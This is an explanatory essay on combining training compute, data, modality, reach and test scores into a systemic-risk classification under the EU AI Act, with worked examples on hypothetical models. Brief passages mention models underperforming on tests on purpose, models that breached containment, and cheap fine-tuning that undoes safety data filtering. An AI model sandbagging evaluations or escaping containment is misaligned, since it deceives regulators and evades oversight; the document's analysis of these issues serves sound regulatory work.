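# Combining compute, data, modality and test results into one risk classification for AI models

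## What the designation decides and how composite indicators work

Classifying AI models by risk means sorting them into groups that carry different duties. Regulators do this under statute, and AI developers do it under their own safety policies. Both have to work from signals that have no common unit, such as how much computation went into training, what data the developer used, whether the model handles text, images or biological sequences, how it scores on tests, and how many people use it. Statisticians face a similar problem when they rank countries by competitiveness or technological progress. They combine many figures into one number, called a composite indicator, and their methods also apply to AI models, though imperfectly.

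The main legal example is the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024. It includes a class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", or systemic-risk models for short. A designation is a formal decision that puts a model into such a risk class.

The developer of a hypothetical Model A used 4 × 10^25 floating point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps) to train it, and A answers 55% of the questions on a hard test correctly. The developer of a hypothetical Model B used a tenth of that training compute, and B answers 80% correctly. A regulator must decide which of the two is a systemic-risk model. The regulator would pick A based on compute but B based on test scores, and there is no rate for converting arithmetic operations into correct answers.

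### What follows from the class

Companies that put general-purpose models on the market, called providers, must all draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content (European Commission, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*). Providers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate the model, test it adversarially by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft (The Star, *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply*, 2025).

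Since 2 August 2026, the Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these duties by inspecting models, restricting access to them and fining providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

### The legal test

Parliament and Council amended the Act in 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing explains that the aim was to address practical obstacles such as missing technical standards. The Omnibus did not change the rules for classifying general-purpose models, which are in Articles 51 and 52. The Commission's online edition of the Act, current to 27 July 2026, marks every passage that the Omnibus changed, and neither article has any marked passages.

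The European Commission's *Article 51* page places a general-purpose model in the class if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that the model has high-impact capabilities, which evaluators establish with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. The second is that the Commission decides the model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts. Under Article 51(2), a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities.

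Model A is therefore presumed to be in the class. Model B, at 4 × 10^24 FLOP, is not, but its test results could still qualify it, either directly as evidence of high-impact capabilities or through a Commission decision.

Those results would have to show high-impact capabilities, which are capabilities that match or exceed those shown by the most advanced general-purpose models, according to the statutory definition quoted in Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*. This standard rises as the best models improve, but the 10^25 figure stays the same until the Commission changes it, which Article 51(3) requires it to do when advances in the state of the art make it necessary. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the figure within months. Experts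 and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission, which describes the threshold as under review, had not committed to one.

Under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the capability condition, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue at the same time that, exceptionally, the model presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the argument insufficient, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk. The Commission may also designate a model that it discovers without being notified. A provider whose model the Commission has designated on the Annex XIII criteria can request reassessment on new grounds after six months. The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it current, subject to the protection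 of trade secrets.

For designations on its own initiative or after an alert, the Commission has to consider seven criteria. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces them in their original wording, and in substance they are:

- (a) the number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts;
- (b) the quality or size of the data set, measured for example in tokens, the fragments into which developers cut text;
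- (c) training compute in FLOP, or a combination of stand-ins such as the estimated cost, duration or energy use of training;
- (d) the input and output modalities (text, images, several at once), the state-of-the-art thresholds for each modality, and special types of input or output such as biological sequences;
- (e) benchmarks and evaluations of capability, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it has access to;
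- (f) high impact on the internal market because of the model's reach, which the law presumes once the provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU;
- (g) the number of registered end-users.

The two numerical presumptions differ in effect. Passing 10^25 FLOP is enough to put a model in the class unless the provider can rebut the presumption. The 10,000-business-user threshold settles only criterion (f), leaving the Commission six other criteria to consider. Those criteria also overlap, since training compute depends on the number of parameters and the amount of data.

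The only guidance on how to combine the seven criteria is in the preamble. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and provides for designation after "an overall assessment" of the criteria. Neither the recital nor the annex sets weights, a formula or a minimum number of criteria to meet. The recital is also slightly inconsistent with Article 51, because it treats significant market impact through reach as a ground for the class in its own right, whereas under the article reach can count only through a Commission decision.

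The Commission can specify the criteria further, but it does not seem to be in a hurry. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note, seen by the news service MLex, in which the Commission ranked the review of the compute threshold among its priorities for the year and moved the systemic-risk criteria down the list.

### Designations so far

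As far as is publicly known, by early December 2026 the Commission had not designated a model by its own decision or published the list that Article 52 requires. The scientific panel, whose alerts can trigger a designation, has existed only since June. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, dated 25 November, covers the first enforcement actions and the questions put to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had breached containment, but does not mention an alert or a designation.

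On 24 August the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. So the office has a working idea of which providers have such models, presumably from their own notifications. Outsiders have much less information. In September the Commission would not even say which model versions are available in the EU, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which several civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The groups ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and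 test results.

If that picture is right, nearly all classifications so far have rested on the compute presumption and self-declaration, and the "overall assessment" has no public precedent. To see how it could work, one has to look at how other fields combine different kinds of measurements.

### Building a composite indicator

The standard manual is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which the OECD prepared with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service. Its running example is the United Nations' Technology Achievement Index, which combines eight figures, including patents per head, telephones, electricity and years of schooling. The Handbook is about ranking countries, but little in its ten steps is specific to countries, and all ten can be applied to Models A and B.

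Step 1 is a theoretical framework, which defines what the number should measure. The Handbook warns that "what is badly defined is likely to be badly measured". Suppose the regulator wants to measure the potential for large-scale harm, and divides it into what a model can do and how widely people use it.

In step 2, the regulator selects the data. It picks three signals: training compute, the share of correct answers on the test, and registered business users. This choice is open to challenge because compute is an input and a test score is an output, and the Handbook advises against mixing the two. An index of innovation performance, for example, should count new products and leave out research spending.

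Step 3 is imputation, which means estimating missing values. B has 9,000 registered business users. A's provider has published no figure, so an analyst estimates 5,000 from comparable models.

In step 4, multivariate analysis, the analyst studies how the signals vary together. Two models are far too few for this, and the Handbook advises against it whenever the sample is small relative to the number of indicators. Across fifty models, compute and test scores might well rise together, and adding them would then partly count the same thing twice.

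Step 5 is normalisation, which converts signals with different units to one scale. A simple method subtracts the lowest value of a chosen range from the raw value and divides the result by the width of the range, which gives a number between 0 and 1. The range for the test is 0 to 100%, and the regulator chooses 0 to 20,000 for business users. Compute varies by factors of ten and more, so the regulator uses its base-10 logarithm, with a range from 23 to 27 (10^23 to 10^27 FLOP). The logarithm of A's compute is 25.6, so its normalised value is (25.6 − 23) / 4 = 0.65.

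| Signal | A, raw value | A, normalised | B, raw value | B, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 4 × 10^25 | 0.65 | 4 × 10^24 | 0.40 |
| Test score | 55% | 0.55 | 80% | 0.80 |
| Business users | 5,000 (estimate) | 0.25 | 9,000 | 0.45 |
| Average, equal weights | | 0.48 | | 0.55 |

Step 6 is weighting and aggregation. A weight sets how much one signal moves the combined score. With a weight of one third on each signal, A scores 0.48 and B scores 0.55.

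The table also illustrates compensability, the degree to which a high value on one signal can make up for a low value on another. B scores 0.25 lower than A on compute and 0.25 higher on the test. These differences cancel in an average with equal weights, so the number of business users determines which model ranks higher, and for A that number is a guess. Other combination rules allow less compensation or none.

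A ranking of countries could stop here, but a classification also needs a cut-off, which is not among the Handbook's ten steps. A model enters the risk class if its score is at or above the cut-off. If the regulator sets the cut-off at 0.5, B is a systemic-risk model and A is not, the reverse of what the compute presumption alone would give.

Step 7, uncertainty and sensitivity analysis, checks how much the result depends on the choices behind it. Here the result depends on them heavily. If A actually has 6,000 business users, not 5,000, its score reaches 0.50 and it joins B in the class. The weights matter too. The original ones are not absurd, but neither is giving compute 0.6 and each of the other signals 0.2, as a regulator that trusts compute most might do. With those weights, A rises to 0.55 and B falls to 0.49, so A enters the class and B leaves it.

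The last three steps concern how the finished score is used. In step 8, the analyst returns to the data and breaks the score into its components. Nearly half of B's 0.55 comes from one test, and a regulator who has to justify a decision would need to know that. In step 9, the analyst compares the score with other indicators, such as a separate measure of harmful use. Step 10 is presentation, where the label "systemic risk" alone would hide how close both models are to the cut-off.

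The Handbook says that building an index depends more on the modeller's craft than on accepted scientific rules. It also describes a long-running dispute between statisticians who think a summary number captures something real and others who would stop at a good set of separate indicators because they consider the weights arbitrary.

### Score, conditions or judgement

A regulator who sides with the second camp must still classify each model, but can do it without a combined score. One way is to list conditions and require a model to meet any of them ("or") or all of them ("and"). Suppose the conditions are more than 10^25 FLOP of training compute, a score of at least 75% on the test, and at least 10,000 business users. The "or" and "and" versions, together with the two weighted averages, make four rules for the same two models.

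| Rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average with equal weights, cut-off 0.5 | out | in |
| Average with weight 0.6 on compute, cut-off 0.5 | in | out |
| Any one of the three conditions | in | in |
| All three conditions | out | out |

Each possible outcome occurs once. The example is somewhat contrived, since both models sit near the thresholds, but borderline models are the ones a regulator and a provider would argue about. Conditions are easy to state and check, and strength on one signal cannot offset weakness on another. They also create sharp cutoffs, so a model with 74% on the test and 9,900 business users fails those two conditions despite nearly meeting both.

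The remaining option is an overall judgement, in which officials weigh all the evidence without a preset formula and give reasons for their decision. The AI Act has elements of all three. Article 51(1) is a list of two conditions joined by "or", the 10^25 presumption is a cut-off on a single signal, and a designation under Annex XIII is an overall judgement.

That last part calls for judgement rather than a weighted average with unstated weights. In its published answers to questions about AI agents, the European Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive" for designation. With an equally weighted average of three signals, a model that has the maximum of 1 on one signal and 0 on the others scores only 0.33, well under a cut-off of 0.5. Officials exercising judgement can designate a model because of a single alarming fact, such as a small model's unusual ability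 to design biological sequences. However, a provider then cannot work out the result beforehand, and two careful officials may disagree. A composite score could still be useful to officials as one piece of evidence, provided that they publish the weights and explain any decision that departs from it.

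## Choosing which signals belong in the classification

Whether officials use a formula or their own judgement, they first need to know which facts about a model count as evidence. That depends on what the class is for. A "systemic risk" class could cover models near the frontier of capability, models that are dangerous in some field regardless of what rival models can do, or models that matter because so many people use them. A signal can be good evidence that a model belongs in one of these groups and nearly useless for another.

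### What the class is for

The AI Act contains traces of all three meanings. It defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, read this as a moving frontier, because legislators who meant the best models on a particular date would have named the date. The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) also mentions reach and covers foreseeable harm to public health, safety and fundamental rights, which does not depend on which model is most advanced. The European Commission describes the class as the "most advanced or most impactful" models. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act builds the uncertainty about systemic risk into the law instead of resolving it.

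The same model can be high-impact under one meaning and not under another. In July 2026 the Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and modify it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 is well behind the leading US systems at exploiting software flaws, and that the UK's AI Security Institute had put the lag of open models at four to seven months. The comparison is a little uncertain because NIST, the US standards body, had to estimate K3's overall cyber capability from a single benchmark with 41 tasks. By a relative standard, then, K3's hacking ability is not high-impact. Yet according to The Decoder, the UK institute also warned that open models are getting better at hacking, and called the resulting danger "persistent and irreversible". A relative standard could put a closed model in the class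 in spring and leave out an open model with the same hacking skill in autumn, although attackers can do at least as much with the open one.

| What the class is about | Signals that bear on it | A model that the other meanings could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Capability near the frontier | Broad test scores compared with the best current models; training compute as an early estimate | A new top-scoring model with few users and no known dangerous skill |
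| Danger in a particular field | Tests of hacking, virology and so on, against a fixed level; dangerous material in the training data | An open model that is months behind the frontier but can write working exploits |
| Impact through wide use | Number of users; tests for bias and factual errors | An older free chatbot with tens of millions of users |

Under Article 51 a model can qualify through its capabilities or its impact, so the regulator can use signals of both. But it should know which of the two each signal measures before combining them.

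### Inputs, outputs and exposure

The Annex XIII criteria also cover different stages of the chain that leads to harm. Parameters, data and compute are inputs to a model, test results describe its outputs, and reach measures how many people those outputs affect.

Statisticians also distinguish reflective signals, which all measure the same underlying quantity, from formative signals, which together make up the quantity. Three thermometers in one room are reflective, so they should agree, and removing one changes little. Rent, food and transport are formative parts of the cost of living. They need not move together, and an index without rent measures something else. Several tests of reasoning are reflective, so a high correlation among them is reassuring. If systemic risk consists of both capability and reach, those two signals are formative, and a regulator cannot drop reach just because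 it correlates poorly with test scores.

Compute fits neither description well. It is a cause of capability, and its value to a regulator lies in prediction. Recital 111 takes the same view, since the European Commission's text of it asks for thresholds and benchmarks that are "strong predictors" of generality, capabilities and systemic risk. Once good test results exist, a prediction of them is worth much less. Heim and Koessler nevertheless defend compute as an initial filter, for reasons that their first-pass ranking of possible metrics makes clear:

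| Signal | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of circumvention | Measurable before development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Low to medium | High | Medium | Yes |
| Amount and quality of data | Medium | Medium | Medium to high | Yes |
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes |
| Capability tests | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No |

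The ranking rests on the two researchers' judgement, and they call it preliminary, but it suggests a sensible way to use compute and test results together. A developer can make a model underperform on a test, but hiding the compute used to train a strong model is much harder. High compute with mediocre scores, as with Model A, is therefore a reason to test again. Model B's low compute is a poor reason to disregard its 80% score, because compute only helps predict the capability that the test measured directly.

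### Why parameters, tokens and compute are mostly one signal

The first three Annex XIII criteria look like three pieces of evidence. For dense models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, they are closer to one. Developers estimate the training compute of such models with the formula

C ≈ 6ND

where C is compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens that the model processes in training. The 6 stands for about two operations per parameter and token when the model makes a prediction, and about four when the training algorithm works out how to correct the parameters. An example from the Commission's guidelines, which PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reproduces, fits the formula: 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens give 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

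Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log C = log 6 + log N + log D

Suppose a regulator averages the logarithms of the three criteria with equal weights. Since log N + log D is the same as log C − log 6, the average is

(log N + log D + log C) / 3 = (2/3) log C − (1/3) log 6

The last term is a constant (about 0.26 in base 10), so the average ranks dense models exactly as compute alone would. A model with 100 billion parameters and 16.7 trillion tokens gets the same score as one with 400 billion parameters and 4.2 trillion tokens, because both took 10^25 FLOP to train. They would get different scores only if N and D were weighted unequally or put on scales of different width, which has the same effect. The score would then depend partly on the ratio of parameters to tokens, and it is hard to see why that ratio should make a model dangerous.

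D differs from the size of a data set only in that it counts a token again each time the model processes it. A developer who trains on a data set of 5 trillion tokens three times has a D of 15 trillion.

This redundancy shifts weight unintentionally. A regulator who gives a fifth of the weight each to parameters, tokens, compute, a test score and business users effectively puts 0.6 on compute, provided the scales match. In the earlier example, raising the weight on compute from one third to 0.6 brought Model A into the class and took Model B out. Including the stand-ins for compute that Annex XIII allows would add to this redundancy.

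Sparse models, also called mixture-of-experts models, send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, so compute depends on the active parameters, not the total. *Kimi K2* (2025), by Moonshot's Kimi Team, describes a model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for any one token. With active parameters, the formula yields 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under the Act's threshold of 10^25. With total parameters, it yields 9.7 × 10^25, a large overestimate that is nearly ten times the threshold.

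If the regulator uses total rather than active parameters in the three-way average, a sparse model's score rises by one third of log(total/active). For K2 the ratio is 32.5, so the increase has the same effect as multiplying its compute by 5.7, the square root of the ratio. K2 would rank level with a dense model trained on 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The gap between total and active parameters can be wider in newer models. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm.

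Total parameters therefore add some information about sparse models, but its value is doubtful. Heim and Koessler point out that a mixture-of-experts design can change the parameter count a great deal without necessarily raising capability or risk. Counting only active parameters makes the figure redundant with compute again. It is probably better to score compute alone and use the other two figures to estimate it when a developer does not disclose it.

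### Training data can raise or lower risk

Compute does not capture what a data set contains. More training tokens usually make a model more capable, which suggests giving data set size a positive weight. However, removing dangerous material from the data can lower one hazard even when the parameter count, token count and compute stay the same.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, showed this with language models of 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on unfiltered text and others on text from which they had removed documents related to biological threats. The strictest filter dropped every document with two or more blocklisted terms, about 8% of the main training set. All the models processed 550 billion tokens, so the formula gives about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP for each. On questions about knowledge that could help with biological weapons, the filtered models fell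 to the level of chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. A more elaborate filter, in which a small classifier reviews the flagged documents, took less than 1% as much compute as training.

The effect of filtering also seems to grow with scale. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical tokens from the training data, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous field. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did about as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute, with no noticeable loss on other subjects. Their experiment cannot show whether that ratio holds for much larger models. If it did, a filtered model trained with 10^25 FLOP would have the medical knowledge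 of an unfiltered one trained with about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on models that read protein sequences, again giving every model the same token budget. They removed viral proteins from the training data and then tested how well the models predicted the effects of mutations. In the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, the correlation between predictions and laboratory measurements fell by an average of 0.124 for viral proteins and hardly changed for others. Most of the drop came from one family, the retroviruses. The drop was only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza, so a regulator worried about pandemic flu would learn little from the average.

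The same experiment shows that the filtering is easy to reverse. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost performance for at most about 80 US dollars of computing time, which by the 6ND estimate is less than half a percent of the original training compute. O'Brien and colleagues describe their own filtered models as resistant to tampering because they withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, far more than earlier safeguards had. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing that safeguard would cost under 100 dollars if the attacker has suitable data. Both descriptions are fair, but a regulator assessing an open-weight model should care more about the dollar cost. O'Brien and colleagues also found that filtering does not stop a model from using dangerous information that a user supplies or that it finds with a search tool.

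Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October 2026, is a test of the method on a large commercial model. Moonshot removed security-related material before publishing the weights and measured the result on its own test of exploiting real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
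| Kimi K3 (predecessor) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the data cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (rival open model) | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate from 9.5% to 19% of tasks, but reversed only about a sixth of its gain over K3. Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot justifies the release on the grounds that the model still trails closed models that have been public for at least three months. Maier also notes that completing 81% of the tasks is high in absolute terms for a model anyone can download.

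Filtering did much less here than in the biology experiments. One likely reason is that Moonshot kept its general coding data, and much of the skill of writing exploits is presumably programming skill. Another is that it made the cuts in the later stages of training, on top of an existing model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) offers a compatible explanation, which is that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

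The jump from K3 to K3.1 Pro also weakens some older advice about compute. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with substantially more post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model that has already learned from bulk text. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the compute used before that stage, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1%. A regulator following that advice today could record nearly the same compute for both models, even though K3 solves a third of the hacking tasks and K3.1 Pro solves four fifths.

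Once compute is known, the size of the data set adds little to the classification. The regulator can't say whether the data's content raises or lowers the risk until it names a specific hazard. Even then, a test of the finished model is better evidence than a description of how the training data was filtered. For open-weight models, the regulator should repeat the test after fine-tuning the model on the material that was filtered out, because attackers can do the same.

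### Modality decides which tests apply

Annex XIII refers to thresholds for each modality, which suggests using modality to decide which tests a model takes and which cut-offs apply. Used this way, modality adds nothing to the score, however many types of input or output the model handles.

*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), takes this approach to the related question of whether a model is general-purpose. It recommends tests that match each model's inputs and outputs. A text model and a speech model can both show reasoning, but they need different versions of the test. A model that handles several modalities counts as competent in an area such as reasoning if it shows that competence in any one modality.

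Awarding points for modality can understate the risk of a biological model. A hypothetical Model C is a protein model about as large as the biggest one that Maiwald and colleagues trained. By the 6ND formula, it needed roughly 6 × 10^21 FLOP, so it scores zero on the compute scale used for Models A and B, which starts at 10^23. It cannot take a general knowledge test. If the regulator awards 0.2 points for each of five modalities (text, images, audio, video and biological sequences), C gets 0.2 and an ordinary chat assistant that handles the first four gets 0.8. The assistant therefore scores much higher, even if C is the one that could help to design a more dangerous virus. If modality is instead a condition that determines which tests a model takes, C takes a test on viral proteins, with a cut-off for that field, and the assistant takes tests in text, images, audio and video.

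The compute threshold also has to change with the modality, if it applies at all. Heim and Koessler report that specialised biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models and depend more on data quality. They are unsure whether a compute threshold makes sense for these tools.

The best argument for adding points for modalities is that modalities can reinforce each other. A model that reads text and photographs might correct a novice's laboratory work in ways a text-only model could not. But a test that includes photographs would measure this benefit directly, while points would raise the model's risk score even if it learned nothing useful from the photographs.

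According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines identify a general-purpose model by training compute above 10^23 FLOP and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. Model C meets neither condition, so it would normally fall outside the rules for general-purpose models, however dangerous it is. The mention of biological sequences in Annex XIII therefore matters mainly for general-purpose models that also process or generate them.

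### Reach and the harms that come from use

Reach is the signal least like the others, and the JRC commissioned a separate study of it. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) defines reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model. This includes someone who types a question into a chatbot, but not someone who reads an AI-written article or sees posts that an AI has selected, because counting such indirect exposure would put almost every internet user within reach of every major model.

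Their proposal is for the companies that give users access to a model to report three figures each month:

- registered users who send the model more than N requests through an app or website;
- for services without registration, internet addresses that send more than N requests;
- users who make more than N requests through a programming interface (API), the channel by which other software calls the model.

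N should be higher than 1, to leave out people who try a model once, but low enough to include casual users. An authority would add up the figures from all companies that offer the same model. This matters for open models, which many firms host, and for APIs, where one registered customer may be a business with a million users. If that business also reports its figures, its users are included in the total. Some people would be counted twice, though Röttger and colleagues expect this to be negligible.

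The study rejects cheaper ways of measuring reach. Downloads, search volume and news coverage measure popularity, and cannot show how many people in the EU used a particular model last month. Surveys fail because most people know they use ChatGPT but not which version of the model they are using. The study does not settle whether the Act allows the authority to demand the monthly reports. It also leaves out individuals who run a model on their own machines. This is reasonable for counting mass use, but it means reach is a poor measure of the risk from a few skilled attackers with a downloaded model.

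Röttger and colleagues argue for counting users as well as testing capabilities, because some harms depend on how widely a model is used and not on frontier capability. A model with a political slant may barely influence any one user, but across millions of conversations it could shift public debate. They make similar arguments about gender and racial stereotypes, a drift towards US cultural norms, and misinformation, for example on climate change. Any reasonably capable language model can have such faults. The researchers think these harms are less severe than the catastrophes feared from frontier models, but "almost certainly materialising right now". They base this on a threat model and did not measure the harms, so the claim is plausible but unproven.

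Röttger and colleagues suggest treating reach as relevant only when a model affects millions of users, whereas Annex XIII of the Act presumes that a model has a high market impact once it has 10,000 registered business users. The two figures are not directly comparable, because 10,000 businesses could serve millions of people or only their own staff.

The study cites Article 3(65) to support using reach. But the article defines systemic risk as risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which hardly describes bias in a popular chatbot with unremarkable capabilities. A provider designated mainly for its user numbers would have a serious argument against the designation. The Commission could reply that Article 51 separately allows designation for an equivalent impact.

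The duties are also poorly suited to harms such as bias and misinformation. Röttger and colleagues found that the four main risks in the third draft of the code of practice, which spells out the duties, all concerned frontier capabilities. Securing a model against theft does nothing about stereotypes, although the general duty to assess and reduce risks could cover them. A user count can't show whether a model is biased, so a regulator that includes reach to address these harms also needs tests for bias and misinformation.

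## Filling gaps in the data and putting signals on one scale

A regulator needs a value of each chosen signal for every model, but developers publish fewer of these values than they used to. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average fell from 58 points in 2024 to just under 41. The indicators and some of the companies were new, so the two averages are not strictly comparable, but most companies scored in both years also lost points. Companies disclosed least about a group of topics that included training data and training compute. For example, AI21 Labs reported 6 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute for its main model in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025.

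Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count its parameters, but the file does not show how many tokens the developer trained it on. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three influential developers of open models, averaged only 30 points for transparency. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

The OECD Handbook separates gaps that arise by chance from gaps that depend on the missing value itself, as when people with high incomes decline to report them. Missing compute figures are probably of the second kind, since a company with an unusually large training run has more to hide from competitors. If so, filling the gaps with the average of the known figures will give estimates that are too low. The Handbook warns that no statistical test can detect this kind of gap.

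### Two ways to estimate training compute

Outside analysts fill many of the gaps with estimates. The research organisation Epoch AI keeps a public database of more than 3,700 models, last updated on 24 November 2026 according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues describe two methods of estimation. One counts operations from the model's design and its training data:

compute = 2 × connections × 3 × training examples × passes through the data

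For dense language models this is the 6ND formula again. The other method starts from the hardware:

compute = training time × number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the chips' actual speed as a share of their peak speed. Sevilla and colleagues recommend assuming 30% for large language models, but say they are uncertain about the figure.

Uncertainty about utilisation can decide a model's legal class. Suppose a developer runs 5,000 chips for 80 days, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second. At 30% utilisation the total is 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the AI Act's threshold. At 25% it is 8.6 × 10^24, and the Act's presumption of systemic risk does not apply. Peak speed is uncertain too, because it depends on the type of chip and the number format (many chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones). Epoch AI's *Estimation* notes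 explain that analysts sometimes have to guess the hardware from the company and the year.

Providers have their own logs, so the harder question for them is which computation to count. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) include an annex on training compute that separates what to estimate from how to estimate it. The legal starting point is Recital 111 of the AI Act, which includes all computation meant to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training text written by another model).

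Outsiders can easily miss the compute used to generate synthetic data. Suppose the 6ND formula gives 7 × 10^24 FLOP for a model, and a second model with 400 billion active parameters generated 5 trillion tokens of its training text. At two operations per parameter per token, generating that text took another 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25. An analyst who knew N and D exactly but left out this compute would wrongly place the model below the threshold.

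The guidelines also set a default for one kind of missing data. According to the European Commission's FAQ, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes the fallback thresholds for companies that cannot know the original figure, which is often the case. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the fallback is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. If the original took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a threshold based on its actual compute would be fifty times higher. Missing information therefore makes the rule stricter, which gives the modifier a reason to ask the original provider for the number.

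### Leaving a gap, filling it or keeping the range

Without such a rule, the analyst has to choose how to handle missing data. A hypothetical Model D answers 70% of the test questions correctly and has 8,000 registered business users, but its developer does not disclose compute. Analysts guess 2 × 10^24 FLOP based on similar models, with a plausible range from 5 × 10^23 to 2 × 10^25. The scales, equal weights and cut-off of 0.5 are the same as for Models A and B.

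| Treatment of the missing figure | Normalised compute | Combined score | In the class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as zero | 0 | 0.37 | no |
| Average the other two signals | none | 0.55 | yes |
| Impute 2 × 10^24 FLOP | 0.33 | 0.48 | no |
| Keep the whole range | 0.17 to 0.58 | 0.42 to 0.56 | undecided |

Averaging the two known signals has the same effect as assuming that the missing value equals their average, 0.55. On this scale, 0.55 corresponds to a training run of about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and there is no evidence for that figure. Counting the missing value as zero is worse, because a developer could then lower its score by withholding a number. Statisticians sometimes delete incomplete cases, but in a classification that would exempt the most secretive developers.

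Imputing a single value gives a definite answer but hides its uncertainty. The OECD Handbook quotes two statisticians who called imputation "both seductive and dangerous", since the completed table no longer shows which numbers are guesses. It recommends multiple imputation instead, in which the analyst draws many plausible values and repeats the calculation with each. If all values in D's range are equally likely on a logarithmic scale, about 44% of the draws put D in the class. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services, uses this approach for uncertain capability scores. It computes the index once per draw and combines the results with Rubin's rules, which add the variation between draws to the uncertainty within each one.

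The range also helps a regulator decide when to ask for more information, which the AI Office can request from providers. It has good reason to ask when the range crosses the cut-off, but doesn't need to when the whole range lies on one side. D reaches the cut-off if its training compute was at least 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the regulator only needs to learn whether D's compute reached that figure.

### Errors in test scores

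Test scores look more exact than compute estimates, but they have errors of their own. If the questions are a random sample, the standard error of a score p on n questions is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

On a 41-task test, like the one NIST used for Kimi K3, a score of 50% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 35% to 65%. With 1,000 questions, the interval would narrow to 47–53%.

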